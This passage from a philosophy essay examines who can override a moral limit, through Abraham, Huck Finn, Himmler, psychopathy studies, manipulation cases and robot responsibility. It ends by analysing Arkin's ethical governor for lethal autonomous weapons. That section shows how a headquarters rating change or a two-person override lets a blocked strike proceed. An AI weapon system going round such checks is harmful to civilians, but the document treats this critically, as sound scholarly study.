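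In Kierkegaard's account, Abraham still cares about right and wrong. His duty to love Isaac becomes relative to a higher duty but does not disappear, and he must love his son with his whole soul. If he hated Isaac, he would be another Cain, and there would be no sacrifice. In ethical terms, he remains a murderer. He could turn back in repentance at any moment, and he can't be sure whether doing so would be right or whether the possibility is a temptation. He can rise above the ethical only after having lived within it, which an infant or a wolf has not done.

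Abraham's story also bears on whether a person must complete an act to override a moral limit. In *What Abraham Intended*, Jech (2025) compares English translations of a Danish verb in Kierkegaard's definition of sin. Several translators describe the sinner as someone who "wants" to set himself against the ethical, which doesn't fit Abraham, who has no desire to kill his son. Jech prefers "intends". On this reading, an urge to do wrong is only a temptation, and sin begins with the intention, whether or not the person carries it out. By intending to kill Isaac, Abraham has already done what matters for Kierkegaard's argument, even though Isaac survives.

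Immanuel Kant had judged Abraham the opposite way some decades earlier. In a passage that Jech quotes, Kant says Abraham should have replied that he was quite certain he ought not to kill his son, but not at all certain that the voice was God's. It is hard to see how Kierkegaard could answer this, since he admits that nobody else can tell an Abraham from a madman. Both agree that Abraham knew what a father owes a son, but they disagree about whether he had a good enough reason to go against that duty.

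### Huck Finn and Himmler

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping his friend Jim escape slavery by raft. The only moral principles Huck knows are those of rural Missouri, which make Jim the property of Miss Watson, and his conscience torments him for robbing her. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting runaway slaves ask him whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white.

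Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads this as a fight between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He points out that Huck has reasons only for the losing side. Huck has arguments about property and ingratitude for betraying Jim, but against it he has only the sick feeling he gets at the thought. By the standard of the commander's half hour, Huck doesn't quite override anything, because he recognises what he takes to be a limit and gives up trying to respect it, but never decides to break it. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, discusses the later debate, in which the philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks he has noticed that Jim is a person like himself but can't put it into words. If so, he is responding to a real moral limit while believing that he is breaking one.

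Bennett's other example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told a meeting of SS generals that most of them knew what it was to see a thousand corpses lying together, and that to have gone through with it and remained "decent fellows" was a page of glory in German history. Bennett argues that Himmler was acting on a morality, though a vile one, and that it overrode his sympathy. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to the division in his mind.

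On this reading, Himmler overrode his pity but believed he was doing his duty, so he did not override a moral limit in the sense that the commander did. This does not excuse him, but it suggests that people who do terrible things do not always know where the limit is. Himmler had moral concepts, including duty, decency and sacrifice, and applied them in a way that made the murder of millions of people seem like an obligation. He also said that nobody must ever write this page of history, so he may have been less sure of himself than Bennett thinks.

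### Leaving morality behind

In *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche thinks people can do something more radical than break a rule for a good reason. They can replace one set of values with another, and he thinks they have done so before. In his account, ancient nobles called themselves good and the people beneath them bad. Out of resentment, the weak and their priests reversed this, calling the nobles' strength evil and their own meekness good. Nietzsche later described the book's three essays as preparation for "a revaluation of all values", a task for people strong enough to make values instead of inheriting them.

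Someone partway through such a change can override an old limit that he still feels bound by. Once he has finished, he no longer overrides it, because he no longer thinks it binds him. He might find the strike on the house contemptible, a coward's way to fight, without thinking that he owed the families anything. But he would know what other people mean by "owed", since he has rejected that idea. Nietzsche remarks at the end of the first essay that "beyond good and evil" does not mean beyond good and bad. In the second, he compares the individual who has outgrown customary morality to the ripest fruit on a tree, the late product of a long training that taught people to make and keep promises. Such a person must first have had a morality to outgrow.

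Walzer finds a similar idea in Machiavelli, who advised rulers to learn "how not to be good". Walzer says that if the cruelties Machiavelli recommended were simply justified, rulers would only have to learn how to be good in a new and more difficult way. The advice makes sense only for a ruler who already accepts ordinary moral standards.

A harder case is a person who gives up morality and puts nothing in its place. Huck does this once the slave-hunters have gone. He feels bad because he thinks he has done wrong, but then realizes he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Doing right is more trouble and would leave him feeling no better, so he decides to do whatever comes handiest from now on. Bennett reads this as Huck giving up morality altogether because he can't imagine having a different one.

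Huck still has his moral categories. He uses them even in his argument for giving them up, which compares the trouble of doing right with the trouble of doing wrong. His decision to stop obeying his conscience does not get rid of it. Later in the novel he feels to blame for something he had no hand in, and complains that a conscience has no more sense than a yellow dog.

Other people say that morality has lapsed for everyone around them. Hanna Levy-Haas, a survivor of the Belsen concentration camp, recorded in her diary an argument with a fellow prisoner, a professor who held that the need to survive had superseded morality in the camp. She answered that this meant betraying one's principles to save one's skin. The professor was trying to persuade her, and he could hardly have made his case without understanding what he was asking her to give up.

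Another commander might order strikes like this one for ten years and end up giving them no more thought than a fuel order. If he could still explain, even with a shrug, why the people in the house had a claim on him, he still recognises moral limits and is overriding them. If he truly can't see that claim any more, he has stopped overriding and become amoral, but he became so over many nights when he did see it. A system built without limits may behave exactly as he does now, but it has no history of recognising such claims and acting against them.

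### Whether the remainder matters to anyone else

The commander's remorse does not change the fact that the forty people are dead. One could therefore object that it is only a fact about his psychology, with little moral significance. The philosopher Kai Nielsen makes a version of this objection to Walzer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen holds that a person who chooses the lesser of two evils has done nothing wrong, and that although she will probably feel guilty, this does not mean she is guilty.

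The British utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought guilt was useful because people who expect to feel it are slower to break good rules. Walzer replies that this works only on people who don't accept Hare's view. Someone who thinks guilt is merely useful has no reason to believe he is guilty, and the more firmly he holds that view, the less guilt he is likely to feel.

Nielsen is surely right that guilt and the feeling of guilt can occur separately. Huck feels guilty towards Miss Watson though he owes her nothing, and Himmler had stomach cramps when he should have felt remorse. But this supports Walzer as much as Nielsen, because it means that what is left over when someone overrides a moral limit need not be a feeling. Walzer imagines a firing squad in which some of the rifles, nobody knows which, hold blanks. If the execution is just, the blanks spare innocent men some pain, and everyone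 should be glad of it. Suppose instead that one of the men believes the prisoner is innocent but shoots anyway, for some weighty political reason. If the chance of a blank comforts him, he can't have taken the prisoner's innocence very seriously. If he did take it seriously, he knows what he agreed to do to the prisoner, whether or not his own rifle held a blank.

If the remainder is a debt, it matters to people other than the commander. It gives others grounds to blame him, however much of the blame belongs to headquarters, and it gives the surviving relatives a claim against him. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations, and someone who breaks it for bad reasons can hardly owe less. The relatives might be owed money, or an honest account of who was in the house and who knew. No reply to the objection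 can change the fact that the dead get nothing from this.

A later success doesn't remove the leader's guilt either. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty suggested that whether such an act was a crime depends on later events, so a leader no longer has to feel guilty once the good he hoped for arrives. Walzer replies that a good outcome can't absolve the leader, though his victims might.

Walzer would also like people who override a moral limit to face something like a penance, with a definite size. Max Weber's tragic politician does evil for good ends and suffers for it ever after, but he suffers in private and decides for himself how much, so nobody can tell whether he is atoning or showing off. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, thought that soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps stay away from communion for three years, a penance that other people could see and that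 came to an end. Modern officials rarely face anything like it, and Walzer admits that he doesn't know who could impose it.

The remainder may also affect what the commander does the next time. If he thinks the limit still stands after the first strike, he has a reason to look for another way, such as asking headquarters about the empty road, before he gives the order. He has no such reason if he thinks the strike cancelled the limit. This is a guess about how people behave, and Walzer offers no evidence for it beyond ordinary experience. Suffering alone is clearly not enough, since Himmler went on killing despite his stomach trouble, without believing that he owed his victims anything.

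## Agents that never had moral limits

A commander who has gone numb after ten years of strikes once had moral limits. Agents that never had any can lack them in different ways. An amoralist could explain to a recruit why killing the forty people is wrong, and then order the strike without reluctance. Someone who fails to grasp moral terms knows that people object to such killings, and perhaps that a regulation forbids them, but doesn't see what is wrong with them. The system built without limits lacks even that knowledge, since the families in the house make no difference to what it computes.

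Indifference and incomprehension are conditions that an agent is in now, whereas "made without moral limits" describes how it came about, so these agents don't fit on one scale from slightly defective to completely empty. An engineer could in principle build an indifferent machine that understood everything, and a person might lose moral understanding through a head injury. So when an agent without limits does something terrible, its history and its present incapacity are separate possible excuses.

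### Understanding what is wrong and not caring

Bernard Williams's *Morality* (1972) describes an amoralist, a ruthless film gangster who looks after his mother or his child when he feels like it but gives no weight to fairness. Williams thought this man was closer to morality than he appears. If he ever helps his mother because she needs help, he already has the idea of doing something for another person's sake, and somebody might get him to extend it to people he has never met. Williams saw no point in arguing with a person who cared about nobody.

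Later debates discuss a colder figure, the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes him as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent. Philosophers disagree about whether he really makes moral judgements.

Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it, at least a little. If a duty officer calls a strike wrong but feels no reluctance to order it, he is either insincere or doesn't fully understand what he is saying. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Externalists hold that judging an act wrong and wanting to avoid it are separate states of mind. They usually occur together, because most people want to do right, but a person could have the judgement without the desire.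 Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite everyday examples of this, including psychopaths and people with depression. David Brink argued in 1989 that internalism makes the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but is unmoved by them, conceptually impossible, although such a person seems easy to imagine.

In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman concedes that internalism is false if it means that moral judgements always suffice to make people act. Internalists therefore allow that other things can defeat the motivation. In Michael Smith's version, from *The Moral Problem* (1994), anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. So a soldier who knows she ought to warn the families but is too depressed to care is not a counterexample. For a counterexample, Brink needs someone who is indifferent and also perfectly rational.

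Smith compares the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that lets her apply colour words correctly. Her perfect record with the word "red" can't settle the dispute over whether she has the concept. In the same way, the duty officer may apply the word "wrong" correctly in every case without having the concept of wrongness. An externalist can answer that the comparison assumes too much, because it treats being motivated by moral judgements as the equivalent of seeing colours.

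Smith's other argument is about people who change their minds. When someone persuades a decent voter that the other party deserves her vote, her motivation reliably changes too. Externalists have to explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right, and Smith thinks acting from that desire is a fetish about morality. Good parents look after a sick child because the child is sick, rather than from a desire to do what is right. But someone who isn't sure what she owes other people, and wants to do right whatever it turns out to be, doesn't sound like a fetishist, so this argument is less damaging than Smith supposes.

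The dispute affects who can override a moral limit. If internalists are right, the duty officer doesn't recognise a limit and so has nothing to override, whereas if externalists are right, he recognises it and overrides it without inner conflict. If a machine labels the strike "wrong" and then carries it out, internalists have a quick reason to deny that the label is a moral judgement. Externalists would need a different reason, such as that the machine doesn't understand the word.

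### What psychopaths understand

Psychopaths seem to be real-life amoralists. Clinicians identify them with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist of traits such as superficial charm, habitual lying and a lack of remorse. According to Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, they make up less than one per cent of the population but commit a very large share of violent crime. Most reason normally and can recite the moral rules. They would be a serious problem for internalism if they also understood those rules.

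The usual test of this began in the 1970s, when the psychologist Elliot Turiel set out to show that young children treat moral rules differently from conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the method. An experimenter tells a child about somebody who hits a classmate, or who wears pyjamas to school, and asks whether the act is wrong, then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine.

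In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths did not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts and see hurting somebody as wrong only in the way double-parking is wrong.

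But the psychopaths in Blair's study said that breaking either kind of rule, moral or conventional, would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said. If they had thought that all rules were conventions, they should have said that breaking any of them is fine once the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that they hoped for early release and wanted to look reformed. This is plausible, but it means that his main evidence consists of answers he himself thought were insincere. One could as easily conclude that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

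In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to pretend. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. The researchers told the offenders in advance that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to sort the acts accordingly, so nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did. The researchers concluded only that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

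Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks this design changed the question. Blair asked people for their own view, he says, while the later study in effect asked them what normal people would think. An anthropologist could do well on such a test in a village whose morality she rejects. Telling people how many acts belonged in each group also made the sorting easier. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in scores, as one would expect if people were working out a pattern. The emotional part of the psychopathy score did predict worse performance. Levy's objection is good, but it doesn't restore Blair's finding, because Blair's participants had a reason to lie. The later study doesn't settle the matter either, since its participants could succeed without believing their answers.

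The test itself may also be at fault. In *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that it can't support the conclusions philosophers have drawn from it. He cites a study in which normal children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional rules once the researchers matched the examples for seriousness.

Research with other methods suggests a partial deficit. Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped run the 2012 study, later used a priming task that measured reactions within a second, too fast for deliberate faking. Words such as "murder" automatically triggered negative responses in prisoners with low psychopathy scores. This effect was weak or absent in those with high scores, though they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. By contrast, *High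 levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do but not in what they judged to be right. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that asked some participants for their own view and others for society's. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are associated with both a different understanding of society's norms and different personal standards.

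The philosopher Victor Kumar holds that psychopaths only partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments", which seems about right.

### Excusing or blaming the psychopath

Suppose a psychopath is unable to see why another person's pain is a reason not to hurt them. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes two views on whether such a person is responsible. The first requires only a general ability to reason about what to do and to govern oneself. The second also requires the ability to grasp and respond to moral reasons.

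Levy firmly holds the second view. He grades actions by their moral content, which depends on what the agent intends and what the agent takes to be relevant. An action has the most moral content when the agent acts for moral reasons, and less when the agent knows those reasons and disregards them, as the commander does. It has the least when the agent doesn't register moral reasons at all, even as something to ignore. Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who doesn't bother to help hunt down a runaway. Huck Finn agonised over much the same choice, but the psychopath is only breaking another rule that means nothing to him, and nobody should condemn him for it. Breaking a genuine moral rule is no different from his point of view, so Levy concludes that his ignorance excuses him in that case too.

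Levy also argues that killing a person cuts off their plans and projects, and that to intend that particular harm, someone must understand what it is to have a life that extends into the future. Some psychopaths seem to have trouble understanding this even about their own lives. One prisoner told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Another felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy admits that this argument doesn't cover the "snakes in suits", the psychopaths who plan well enough to have careers, and that moral understanding may vary by degrees among psychopaths.

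Matthew Talbert thinks psychopaths can be blamed for what they do. In *Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons* (2008) and *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021), he starts from the fact that psychopaths act deliberately and make judgements about reasons. A man who robs a woman for her money, knowing that it will hurt her, has judged that her pain is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this shows enough disregard for her to justify her resentment, whether or not the robber could have seen things differently. This also answers Levy's comparison with the runaway slave, because in that case nobody has suffered from the psychopath's indifference.

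Gary Watson takes a middle position, according to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. On this view, a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses his character, so others can judge him cruel. But he isn't accountable for it, so nobody can fairly demand better of him or punish him for falling short. Shoemaker also separates judging someone's character from holding them to account. Although he rejects the evidence from Blair's test, he thinks emotional deficits can leave psychopaths insensitive to moral reasons, and so not criminally responsible.

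Dana Nelkin disagrees with both Watson and Talbert. She argues that someone who can't recognise moral considerations can't disregard them in the way that makes a person cruel. A dog that takes a child's sandwich shows no respect for her, but it doesn't disrespect her either. Talbert can answer that a psychopath, unlike a dog, knows that the sandwich is hers and that she will cry. The argument therefore depends on how much someone must understand to disregard moral considerations in this way. If most psychopaths partly understand morality, as the evidence suggests, most of them probably deserve some blame, though less than the commander.

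None of this makes the system built without limits blameworthy. It fits Levy's lowest grade exactly, since it doesn't register the families even as something to ignore. Talbert's argument doesn't apply to it, because it never judged that their deaths were no reason to hold fire. A planning system that estimated forty deaths and gave them zero weight in a formula would look more like Talbert's psychopath, but he would still have to show that this weighting is a judgement about reasons.

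### JoJo, the tyrant's son

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines a man whose upbringing gave him terrible values. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. He follows his father around all day, comes to admire him, and as an adult sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this kind of person, his answer is a wholehearted yes.

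Wolf challenges the view that people are responsible for acts that come from their deepest selves. On this view, an agent's will must govern the act, and the agent's own values must govern the will. JoJo meets both conditions, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She also requires the deep self to be sane, meaning that the person can know right from wrong and see the world as it is.

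Wolf excuses JoJo because he can't now tell that torture is wrong. His childhood explains how he came to be that way, but it isn't the excuse itself, since nobody chooses the values they grow up with and Wolf doesn't excuse everybody. A brother with the same upbringing who had somehow come to see what was wrong with torture would be responsible for torturing people. Wolf also partly excuses slaveholders and Nazis whose societies misled them, which many readers will find too generous.

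Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people share Wolf's reaction to JoJo. They asked students at Bowling Green State University to rate his blameworthiness from 1 to 7. Students who read only that he was a sadistic dictator gave him an average of 5.8, and half of them chose 7. Those who also read about his childhood in a country cut off from the outside world gave him an average of 4.77, so the upbringing lowered the blame but didn't come close to removing it. But the students may not have accepted that he was incapable of knowing better. When Faraci and Shoemaker had taught the case, their students resisted Wolf's conclusion mainly because they couldn't believe that JoJo would fail to see that torture is wrong.

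### Ernie and Professor Plum

JoJo has a bad origin and now lacks certain abilities. To test whether a bad origin alone excuses an agent, we need an agent with a bad origin but intact abilities. Philosophers have invented several such agents, mostly to attack compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do.

The American philosopher Alfred Mele's example is Ernie. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen thirty years from now. She knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She creates that egg in a woman called Mary. Ernie grows up, thinks the matter over and does what Diana planned. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set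 out the argument that philosophers build on such cases:

- The manipulated agent isn't responsible for what he does.
- He doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
- So an ordinary person in a deterministic universe isn't responsible either.

Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion with four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning strongly egoistic just before he decides. In Case 2, they program him in advance, much as Diana designs Ernie. In Case 3, he grows up in a society that trains him to be egoistic, and in Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so readers should excuse Plum in Case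 4 too.

The conclusion is hard to accept, and critics have attacked both premises. Michael McKenna takes the cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded reader should be undecided about whether the ordinary man in Case 4 is responsible, and if the cases don't differ, she should be undecided about Case 1 too. Harry Frankfurt held that a person's freedom in choosing doesn't depend on what caused the conditions behind the choice, so in his view Ernie is as responsible as anyone else. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer replaces the goddess Diana with two parents who have a child because they want him to do a particular thing thirty years later. The parents' plans seem irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible for doing it, and Fischer sees no reason why Diana's should matter more. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary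 people's intuitions about cases like Ernie's don't support the argument.

Manipulation partway through a life is different. In another of Mele's examples, psychologists replace a gentle woman's values overnight with those of a man who enjoys killing, and the next day she kills a neighbour. Many readers excuse her but blame the man whose values she received, because he cultivated his own cruelty. They may respond the same way if a freak electrical storm changes her, which suggests that they aren't simply moving the blame to the psychologists. They seem to excuse her because the change bypassed the values she already had, whereas Ernie had no earlier values to bypass.

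This helps settle whether it matters that the stripped system once had a rule. Its history is like that of the woman who lost her character overnight, while the history of the system built without limits is like Ernie's. But the woman lost a character that was hers, whereas the stripped system lost a comparison with the number ten. Unless that rule was already a moral limit for the machine, deleting it wronged the machine no more than leaving it out would have.

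### Reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known test for sorting these cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their test, an agent is responsible for an act if it came from a way of making decisions that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The agent must be able to recognise reasons for acting otherwise (receptivity) and to act on them (reactivity). The reasons it recognises must form a pattern that other people can follow, and at least some must be moral. The requirement for reactivity is much weaker. It is enough that the agent would act otherwise for some good reason in some possible situation, so a weak-willed person is still responsible. The commander, who sees the reasons clearly and could have acted on them, is clearly responsible.

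If externalists are right, the amoralist is in the same position as the commander. He can recognise moral reasons, and his lack of interest in them excuses him only if he would be unable to act on them in any circumstances. Psychopaths' responsibility depends on whether they are receptive to moral reasons. Blair and his successors tried to measure this, and the mixed results support partial responsibility. JoJo is excused only if, as Wolf says, he can't recognise that torture is wrong. Ernie recognises reasons and acts on them, so he is responsible despite Diana's role in creating him.

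Plum in Case 1 is harder, because Pereboom describes him as responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza can appeal to their other requirement, that the way of deciding be the agent's own. People meet it, usually while growing up, by coming to see themselves as the source of their actions and as fair targets for praise and blame. Plum never took this attitude toward reasoning that starts when someone presses a button. History therefore matters for Fischer and Ravizza because the agent must have taken this attitude at some point, which is possible even if a designer was involved.

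The system built without moral limits may respond to an expired authorisation code, but nothing the operator could tell it about the families would change what it does, so it isn't receptive to any moral reason. It has also never come to see itself as a fair target for blame. Its present condition is enough to excuse it, so it would be excused even if lightning had assembled it by accident.

### Programmed histories

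In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a more capable machine would not be responsible even if it passed every test of present ability, because other agents gave it its character. They noticed that critics usually name some capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or empathy, and that engineers then promise to build it. So they assume that the engineers succeed, and consider a robot that has emotions, reflects on its values and understands the consequences of its actions.

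Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's account of when a value is authentically a person's own. A value is compelled if the person can't get rid of it, even by indirect means, and didn't arrange for this herself. Mele extends this to an agent that a devil creates with its values already fixed. The agent had no earlier capacities for the devil to bypass, but its values are still compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this. A learning robot may surprise its makers, but it needs some objective before it will learn anything, such as a reward function to maximise, and it can't shed that objective. They contrast it with a mercenary who takes his values from a tyrannical father, kills for a living, grows uneasy and ends up as a peace activist. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) repeats the argument from history.

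The obvious reply is that genes and parents program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that being shaped from outside undermines responsibility only when it happens in the wrong way. But they also say that a compelled value needn't come from an agent. If so, evolution could compel values just as an engineer could. Babies are born with a dislike of pain and a need for company that they didn't choose and mostly can't shed, and everything they learn later builds on these. Either this undermines human responsibility too, or an agent with an unchosen starting point can still be responsible if it can revise enough of what it builds on top. The mercenary is responsible because he could revise his values, so there would be a strong case for also holding responsible a robot that could do the same.

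Their argument would also apply to machines that refuse. If an engineered character can't earn blame, it presumably can't earn praise, so a robot that spared the families out of engineered compassion would deserve no credit for it. In Mele's human version, psychologists turn the killer into a kind man overnight, and he begins doing charitable deeds. Many people think he deserves no credit for them, though some philosophers disagree. The argument from history is unnecessary for the system that bombs the house, because that system has no capacity for moral judgement whose origin anyone could question.

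### Where the comparison with psychopaths fails

People sometimes call a weapon without moral limits a psychopath because, like a psychopath, it does not hold back out of concern for the victim. But a psychopath has interests of his own. He can be hungry, bored or in pain, and prison takes years from his life. Levy quotes a rapist who could not understand why his victims were frightened and who said, "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". He misjudged their fear by drawing on his own experience, which a program that matches a target to a house cannot do because it has never felt fear.

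A psychopath also knows what the rules forbid and that other people take them seriously. Levy cites studies in which people high in psychopathy scored lower than others on harm and fairness but at or near normal levels on authority, loyalty and purity. Other people can therefore argue with him, threaten him or appeal to his pride, and some of this may work. The operators of a system built without limits, by contrast, can change what it does only by changing its inputs or its code.

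An excuse also protects a psychopath from punishment he doesn't deserve, which it can't do for the machine. Other people still have duties towards him, because he has to live somewhere. Sinnott-Armstrong would have courts find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure units that concentrate on treatment. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, mentions the apparent senselessness of holding robots accountable as one of the usual grounds for denying that they are responsible. The system built without limits has no interests, so it can't suffer punishment, deserved or not, and its owners could wipe its memory after the strike without asking whether that was fair to it.

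## Whether a machine with built-in rules has moral limits

The rule-bound system only compares an estimate with the number ten, so it is easy to deny that it has a moral limit. A more serious design would be a fairer test. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army, built a prototype of what they called an ethical governor, software that checks a robot's proposed attacks against the laws of war and blocks those that break them.

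### How the ethical governor works

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a "bolt-on" component between the part of a robot that decides what to do and the part that controls its weapons. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds. The component receives the robot's proposed attack, its sensor readings, intelligence from a military network, and a set of constraints. Long-term memory holds the constraints that come from the laws of war, and short-term memory holds those that come from the rules of engagement, the orders about when and where a particular mission may use force.

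Each constraint is a record with several fields. One marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, one switches it on or off, and one holds a logical formula. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

When the robot proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns the incoming data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
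2. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack unless at least one of them requires it. Arkin's group wanted a robot to kill only when its mission obliges it to, and not whenever the law would allow it.
4. It takes the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would destroy the target with the least other damage. If that damage is still too high, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

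The amount of damage the governor allows depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. At 1, it allows no harm to civilians or their property. At 2 it allows low damage, at 3 and 4 medium damage, and at 5 even high damage. Arkin's group made these values up for the prototype.

The governor was tested on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. American forces found a group of Taliban in the same situation in 2006 and declined to bomb them. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another test, a convoy stops between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

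A human can override the governor described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009). A single operator can stop an attack that the governor has allowed, without giving a reason, but forcing through an attack that it has blocked takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior. The operator must first read which constraints the attack would break and tick them off one by one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his co-authors consider the machine from then on to be an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous robot. They also suggest that it may be wise not to let humans force through blocked attacks at all, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

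Arkin called the steps in his longer original report "very preliminary". The report's conclusions appear in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). Arkin later told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

### The strike on the house, with numbers

To apply the governor to the house strike, we have to invent some numbers. We'll count one to five civilian deaths as low damage, six to twenty as medium, and more than twenty as high. The supply officer is easy to replace, so headquarters rates him 2. The mission's orders include an obligation to attack listed officers, and no prohibition covers an ordinary house.

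The governor begins with the heavy bomb, which would kill all forty civilians. That is high damage, and a rating of 2 allows only low. It then tries a small missile through the officer's window, which would kill about twelve people in the next rooms. That is medium damage, which is still too much. The drone's gun can't reach him through the roof. With no weapons left, the governor blocks the attack and reports why, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan. Other inputs give other results:

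| Situation | Expected civilian deaths | Officer's rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, correct count | 40 (high) | 2 | Blocked |
| House, clerk types 4 | 4 (low) | 2 | Strike |
| House, headquarters raises the rating | 40 (high) | 5 | Strike |
| Empty road in the morning | 0 (none) | 2 | Strike |

The governor does well in the first and last rows. It stops the strike and then allows the one the soldier would have suggested. It fails on the clerk's error, as the simpler rule did. The third row is more troubling because nobody overrides anything. Headquarters types 5 instead of 2, no second person has to agree, and no message goes to the lawyers. The heavy bomb now passes at the first attempt, so the governor never tries the small missile that would have spared most of the families.

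The rules would have protected a hospital better than the house, because the prohibition on attacking hospitals applies whatever the rating. That prohibition at least resembles a moral limit, since it rules out the attack however useful the attack would be. The rule that protects the house doesn't, because a high enough rating permits any number of deaths. In law, headquarters can't make forty deaths proportionate by changing the rating.

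### Morality without a mind

A printed copy of the Geneva Conventions states many limits but has none of its own. The governor is more than a book because its rules change what the robot does. Does that mean the attack on the hospital is ruled out for the robot itself, or only for the people who wrote the rule?

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) offers the easiest way to reach the first answer. It discusses good and evil acts by machines without asking whether machines have minds. On their account, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. To be an agent at that level, it must respond to stimuli, change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. Morality is a threshold the observer defines on those features. An agent is good if all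 its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

The governor only partly fits Floridi and Sanders's account of agency. Its constraints stay fixed during a mission, so someone watching on the night of the strike doesn't see it change its own rules. Arkin's wider design includes a component that can adjust the constraints between missions, so someone watching for a month might see an agent. Floridi and Sanders could accept both results because they treat agency as relative to what the observer looks at.

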